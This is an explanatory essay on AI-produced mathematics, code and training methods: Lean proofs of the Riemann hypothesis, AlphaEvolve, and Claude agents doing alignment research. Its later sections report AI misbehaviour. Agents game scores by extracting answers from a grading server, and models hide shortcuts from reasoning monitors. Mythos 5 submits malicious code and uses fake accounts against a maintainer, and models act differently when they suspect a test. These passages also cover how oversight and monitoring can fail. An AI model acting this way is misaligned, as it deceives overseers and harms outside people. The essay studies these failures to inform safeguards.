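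The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that, for flat-sided shapes in many dimensions, the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. This interests people who work on planning and scheduling problems, because a standard method for solving them moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a shape.

OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November. A single shape couldn't have refuted the conjecture, since some power is always large enough for one shape. The disproof therefore had to cover infinitely many shapes, and Lean accepted it, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026). In early December, less than two weeks after the release, it was too soon to judge how well specialists would come to understand the disproof.

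The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs that make it equal zero. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of them are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros without finding an exception, but this did not prove that the rest were on the line.

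Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but improved a long-standing bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof that he had made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take about 16 years.

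The checks took about a day. By that evening all 175,187 files had compiled without errors, according to a running log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers accepted it, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it.

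People understand some of how the proof was found. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

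The size of the code probably makes the proof look harder than it is. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages, not the 250,000-plus that Alpöge first gave as a joke, and that he suspects most of it is unnecessary. Lean code can also be very long when the argument is familiar. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that it follows an account from 1995, which number theorists have had decades to study.

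Specialists have also started explaining the Riemann proof to one another. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* mentions a talk in Cambridge that packed the lecture theatre.

On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Mathematicians can read Masullo's draft but can't yet rely on it, whereas they can rely on Alpöge's proof without being able to read it.

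### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement is the one people care about.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. The Lean statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

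Writing a formal statement that is false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove it and the error soon shows up. It is more dangerous to write one that is too weak. If someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally required the exponent n to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify. The "theorem" would then have a one-line proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's equation.

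In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, though a hurried reader could easily assume so. The code that does match is still valuable because a checker catches mistakes like the sign error that led OpenAI to retract three of the papers without code.

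The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much safer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described adding it to Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The one-line statement is that wherever the zeta function is zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, except at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at 1. (The function has no true value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.) Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

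He also proved similar results for a wider family of functions. The release supplied its own formal statements of these results, so fewer people had examined them beforehand. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause and shows that two of them would be false if "greater than" were replaced with "at least".

Other statements are far too long for this treatment. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This is reasonable, since an error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

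### Could the checker be wrong?

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. For many years people found very few such bugs, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so Lean's check alone would have left some doubt about that proof.

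For this reason, Lean's developers advise people to export important proofs and run them through several checkers written by different programmers. The export contains only the proof, so malicious code in the original files can't interfere. But separately written programs can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found, and a flaw in Lean's logic could affect every checker that implements that logic.

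Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement if ordinary set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Some trust is still necessary, because the proof about con-leche needs a checker too. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

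### What an unread proof is worth

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, Alpöge's code isn't a proof. This is largely a dispute about the word "proof". Mathematicians have published many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and they can now drop the "if" whether or not they call the code a proof.

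But De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing. Jeannot lists what scientists do with theories they understand: they find errors, think of new hypotheses by analogy and connect different fields. The checker finds errors but doesn't help with the rest. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for explaining it, so that the result gets its "right proof rather than its first proof". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) expects mathematicians to come to understand the new proof collectively.

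Intellectual debt is less dangerous in mathematics than in medicine. A drug with an unknown mechanism may fail in patients unlike those in the trial, whereas a correct theorem holds in every case its statement covers. While mathematicians can't follow the proof, they mainly lose the chance to use its ideas elsewhere.

### Why proofs can't replace experiments

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but only observation can show whether those assumptions are true of the physical world. In 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which scientists use to study moving fluids, sometimes predict that a fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI said that Lean had certified the proof. Scientific American points out that infinite speed is impossible in nature. The theorem is correct about the equations, but in those cases the equations no longer describe a real fluid.

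A proof checker would also have accepted the argument for the heart-rhythm drugs: anything that reduces extra heartbeats reduces deaths, and the drugs reduce extra heartbeats, so they reduce deaths. The logic is valid, but the first assumption is false.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, makes a similar contrast. A neural network at Google DeepMind found patterns in the mathematics of knots. Its reasoning was opaque, but this didn't matter because mathematicians could prove the theorems it suggested. Biologists can't prove AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. In an analysis of 74 structures of one family of receptors, AlphaFold 3 got the overall shapes right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. A drug designer needs to know exactly where those molecules go, so someone still has to check their positions by experiment.

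### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose that scientists keep track of which findings they understand. They call a finding verified if people have checked it by methods their field accepts, such as formal proof, replication or a clinical trial. A verified finding is also understood if members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. Alpöge's theorem is verified but not yet understood. General anaesthesia had the same status for more than a century.

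They suggest four rules:

- **Labelling.** Authors who publish a result found by AI say whether anyone understands the reason it is true.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what science is for.

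The labelling rule is weak where people have a wrong explanation. The Navy's physicians credited the acid in lemon juice, so the Navy would have labelled the juice as understood and still bought the wrong fruit. Understanding also comes in degrees, as Heidari and Mohseni accept, so a yes-or-no label doesn't suit a proof that its author partly understands.

The rules allow people to use a treatment before anyone understands it, as long as they label it honestly. Heidari and Mohseni make a separate exception for urgent research where a faster answer would save many lives. Scientists could then hand even the investigation and interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically whether to allow it, and people must keep control of the goals. Researchers must disclose that they used the exception, and explaining the results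 must be a priority later. A democratic decision could be slow in an emergency, so a government would probably need to settle the procedure in advance.

Their case assumes that AI is already better than people at the core tasks of science, so it doesn't rest on AI's current mistakes. One of the five objections they answer is that insisting on understanding could delay cures and lead to deaths. They reply that doctors can use a treatment as soon as trials show it works, while researchers look for the reason. They add that people who can't explain a treatment are less able to foresee and correct its failures.

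Two more objections are that scientists have always relied on experts and instruments they don't understand, and that science loses understanding all the time. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when one scientist no longer knew something, someone else usually still knew it and could answer questions about it. But AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it.

The last two objections concern the role of AI. The first is that if AI systems became members of the scientific community, their understanding might count as the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that it would still not help people govern their own world. The second is that an AI that knew human values perfectly might choose research questions better than people do. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to predicting an election, where even a perfect forecast couldn't replace the vote because the result gets its authority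 from people deciding.

Heidari and Mohseni concede one remaining objection, that money and time spent explaining results that already work can't go into finding new ones. If each of OpenAI's 722 papers took one mathematician a month to explain, all of them would take about 60 years of work, and the Riemann proof alone may take a team several years. The priority rule helps a funder choose which results to explain first, but it doesn't settle whether explaining a drug that already works is a better use of the money than testing a new one.

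## Code and training methods discovered by AI systems

People usually judge a program by a score, such as how fast it runs or how often it is right, whereas a proof is either valid or not. AI systems can now search for programs that score well, and for better ways to train other AI systems. Google uses a rule found this way to help run its data centres. But AI systems have also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

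### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It works rather like the genetic algorithm that produced Thompson's tone circuit, except that a language model proposes the changes. The user supplies a simple working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate and scores it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

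1. The system picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, and a language model writes an edit.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
4. The new program goes into the database with its scores. Later rounds favour high scorers but keep some variety.

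The search can tolerate many mistakes by the language model, because a program that doesn't work gets a low score and has little influence on later rounds. A mistake in the evaluator is more serious. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to specify and adjusting the scoring to guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

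### A scheduling rule for data centres

Google's Borg software decides which machine will run each computing job. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the idle capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the machines. For each machine, let c be the fraction of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule is

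score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 processors, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine does worst because the job would take half its processors and only a tenth of its memory, so later jobs might leave a lot of memory stranded. The last two terms of the formula produce this penalty. They add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ.

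It's harder to see why the rule prefers the third machine to the first. An engineer might reasonably fill the smaller space and save the larger one for a big job. Anyone can read what the rule does, but why it works well depends on the mixture of jobs Google runs, so it might do badly somewhere else.

Google scored the candidate rules in a simulator that used records of past jobs, then tested the best one on recent records that the search hadn't used. It beat the existing rule, so Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements there agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year.

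The rule couldn't do much damage because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule would waste capacity, but it wouldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

Google could instead have trained a neural network to place the jobs. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it more easily. That fits Rudin's view that people can often get a model they understand without giving up accuracy, though it is only one example, reported by the company that made the tool.

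AlphaEvolve has also improved code and circuits whose output must stay the same, so each new version can be checked exactly against the old one. It sped up one heavily used piece of AI software by 32%. The team compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can check that a circuit gives the right outputs even if its design looks strange. A new method of training AI can't be checked against the old one in this way, because it is supposed to produce a model that behaves differently.

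### AI agents as researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which copies of its model Claude did AI research as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small models, one with about eight times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the other. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

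PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

For example, suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, and their best method reached 0.97. The agents' work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings on a forum.

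This comparison favors the agents because the people were adapting published methods and had far fewer working hours. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test. The methods' performance elsewhere is therefore better evidence, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports it.

| New setting | Best method | Second method |
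|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to maths problems | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Judging computer code | 0.47, about double the best human-tuned result | Worse than the weak teacher alone |

The second method relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much worse for code than for maths. Someone who knew that could have predicted the failure, so even a rough explanation of a method helps people predict where it will stop working.

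The researchers also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method, with a simple way of getting the model's opinions, so this isn't strong evidence that the methods fail on large models. But the researchers also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given, much as Thompson's search exploited features of one corner of a particular chip.

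### Gaming the score

The agents exploited some things that had nothing to do with the problem. In the maths task, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In the coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

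In another trick, an agent extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one answer, resubmitting the whole set, and seeing whether the score went up. This can greatly inflate a score. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ideal student is 20 percentage points. An agent that extracted the answers to 200 questions on which it was guessing at random would correct about 100 mistakes. That would add 10 percentage points to its accuracy and 0.5 to the PGR without improving the training method.

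Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. They disqualified the entries they caught using tricks. They had also held back a second set of harder or different questions to expose methods that relied on accidental patterns in the data. In maths and coding, some of these methods did well on the second set too, because it contained the same patterns.

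Such behaviour is common, and it doesn't require a recent language model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding surprising solutions, most of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to make it look as if it had succeeded.

Anthropic tried to control the problem in a larger follow-up, in which Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in other models. Another AI system read every proposed method before it ran. Anthropic then tested the agents' methods on unseen questions and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the best ones still worked. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced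 researchers, who couldn't test and revise their ideas.

Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents at work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. This is a minimum, since Claude may have missed some. It looked partly at the agents' written reasoning, where attempts to cheat still tend to show up, but Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

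### "Alien science"

Anthropic uses the phrase "alien science" for research by AI that people might be unable to check. One method from the first experiment hints at this. It keeps only half of the teacher's labels, partly by checking whether examples that the strong model represents similarly have the same label. Wen and colleagues call the idea alien, but it makes some sense, because a label that disagrees with those of similar examples is more likely to be wrong.

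None of the agents' methods is really an unexplained output yet. People have been able to follow them, and understanding and checking a method took far less time than inventing it would have. But the researchers expect AI systems that are rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest training the agents to be legible, meaning that people can follow their work.

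### Judging results or judging steps

AlphaEvolve's evaluator and the PGR are both forms of outcome-based supervision, in which work is judged by its measured result. In process-based supervision, the supervisor judges whether each step makes sense to them.

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, argued for the other approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. The engineers couldn't launch a thousand telescopes and keep the best. Trial and error is also impractical for many other important questions, including long-range forecasts and policy choices, because the results arrive too late to learn from. Stuhlmüller and Byun also argued that very capable systems trained on outcomes would have strong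 incentives to game whatever people measured.

The 2025 paper *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested a version of this idea. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write easy tests, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With the MONA method, the reward for writing the tests depended on a supervisor's judgment of them, not on whether the program later passed. The model then had nothing to gain from writing easy tests, and its programs were better.

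In another experiment, a simulated agent under ordinary training learned to block the camera monitoring it, which let it collect more reward than its designers intended. With MONA, the agent didn't learn to do this because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward, so the supervisor didn't need to recognise the trick. But MONA doesn't prevent tricks that earn reward in a single step, and agents trained with it miss good plans when the supervisor doesn't see the value of the first steps.

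That second drawback could be large. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move broke so many conventions that some people thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped win the game, and Go players now study such moves. Dharna and colleagues present the move as an example of AI creativity, but expert supervisors would also have marked it down if they had judged each move by whether it made sense to them.

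Claude's agents succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so requiring the researchers to approve each approach in advance might have blocked some of the best ones. In early trials, the agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Without that sequence, they first ran experiments that needed little compute and did the compute-heavy training only if those worked.

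However, the researchers could understand the successful methods once they had seen them. A supervisor could therefore let an agent explore freely but require that people understand a method before anyone uses it outside the laboratory. This rule would exclude only methods that nobody can understand even after seeing them. It would be sensible for methods of training powerful AI, where a mistake could affect everything the model does, but excessive for a faster circuit that engineers can check against the old one.

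AlphaEvolve offers another compromise. Its search selects programs by their results, but it produces code that people can read, and users can also have a language model score each candidate for simplicity. This works best for small programs, because a search can produce hundreds of lines that nobody has time to understand. Simplicity then becomes a proxy for what people need, which is to know what the program will do in unusual conditions.

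### Whether the AI's own explanation helps

If people can't follow a method, they can ask the AI system to explain it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of cheating. If an agent writes that it is going to extract the answers from the server, that is useful evidence, and someone should look at what it submits. An explanation that mentions no cheating is much weaker evidence, because a model can leave out the steps that matter.

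Training can make a model's shortcuts harder to detect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without any mention more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the amount of open discussion a misleading measure of honest work.

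OpenAI researchers had found a similar pattern in deliberate experiments. According to *CoT Monitoring*, penalising suspicious reasoning helped at first, but under stronger pressure models learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Google cites its accident as an example of why it avoids penalising a model's written reasoning. This is a problem for legibility training, which would have to reward clear explanations without rewarding ones that merely look innocent.

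An explanation can also be wrong without such a penalty. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network. The test allowed internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

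In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its answers about harm were a poor guide to what it would do.

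Explanations are most useful when someone can check them against something else. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the online author peralice (2026) tested an Anthropic model on tasks that offered an easy way to cheat. An automated grader flagged some solutions that looked honest from the model's description, and peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. Reading the code settled the question, because its numbers differed from those in the description and it did something materially different from what the model had described.

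Researchers can similarly treat an explanation of a training method as a prediction. If an agent's explanation is that its method works by removing wrong labels, they can count how many of the removed labels were wrong and test whether the method stops helping when all the labels are correct. Researchers took this approach with the AI tool's account of how the antibiotic enterololin works, and confirmed the drug's target by altering bacterial genes. An explanation from an unreliable source is still useful if the check comes from a reliable one.

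Checking what AI agents do may get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Models that say they are being tested

AISI also ran newer Claude models through the replayed incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that they attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. The drop in attacks could come from better training, recognising the test, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

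In an experiment, peralice tried to separate the two by comparing how often models cheated on a task with and without one added line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on being told about a test. But a tester who measured it only with the line would have thought it nearly five times more honest than it was without the line. The work took a couple of days and used a very obvious cue, and peralice calls it tentative. The line might also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, but either way, the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

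Li and colleagues showed only that models can often tell tests from real use, whereas this result suggests that the information can change what they do. A model that passes its tests may still have hidden behaviour, as Volkswagen's cars did.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excusing a model's bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real, as evaluators are sometimes tempted to do. Mythos 5 thought its targets were simulated when they were real people, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't guarantee that it will behave better outside one.

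### Independent tests, varied conditions and reversible use

These problems affect AI systems more than they affect most of the things those systems produce. Google's scheduling rule is a few lines of arithmetic, and an engineer can see that nothing in it detects a simulator. A large program can contain more unexpected behavior, and a newly trained model can contain the most. So people can often reduce the risk by asking an AI system for a small product they can inspect, instead of letting the system make the decisions itself.

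Independent tests can prevent much of the score gaming. Someone other than the agent's operator can keep a set of questions on a separate system, accept one submission, and report the result only at the end. The agent then can't extract answers or pick the luckiest of many attempts. The questions should come from different people and sources, because the second question sets in Anthropic's first experiment shared the accidental patterns that the agents had exploited. Testing many methods this way is expensive, so it makes sense to test only the methods that someone plans to use.

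Varying the conditions helps in two ways. A method that works on several kinds of task and several sizes of model is less likely to depend on one lucky feature, as the follow-up experiment tried to establish. Testers can also change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the behaviour changes, as peralice's experiment did with an added line. But a model may respond to cues that no tester has thought to change.

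The third reply is to make adoption reversible, so that the remaining mistakes do limited harm. Google could return to its old scheduling rule if the new one began wasting capacity. It could also leave the old rule running on a small share of machines to check whether the new one was still better as the mix of jobs changed. A developer with a new training method could likewise keep the old model available while rolling out the new model in stages, starting with low-stakes work.

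This works less well for actions that reach other people. Switching off Mythos 5 wouldn't undo a message that a software maintainer had already read, so an agent's access to the outside world should probably widen more slowly than its use inside a closed system. It also works badly if a faulty model has helped to train its successors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for training accidents like Google's and points out that later models could partly inherit misleading habits of reasoning from the affected ones. Withdrawing the first model wouldn't remove those habits. Developers would need records of which models learned from which, and might have to retrain several of them.
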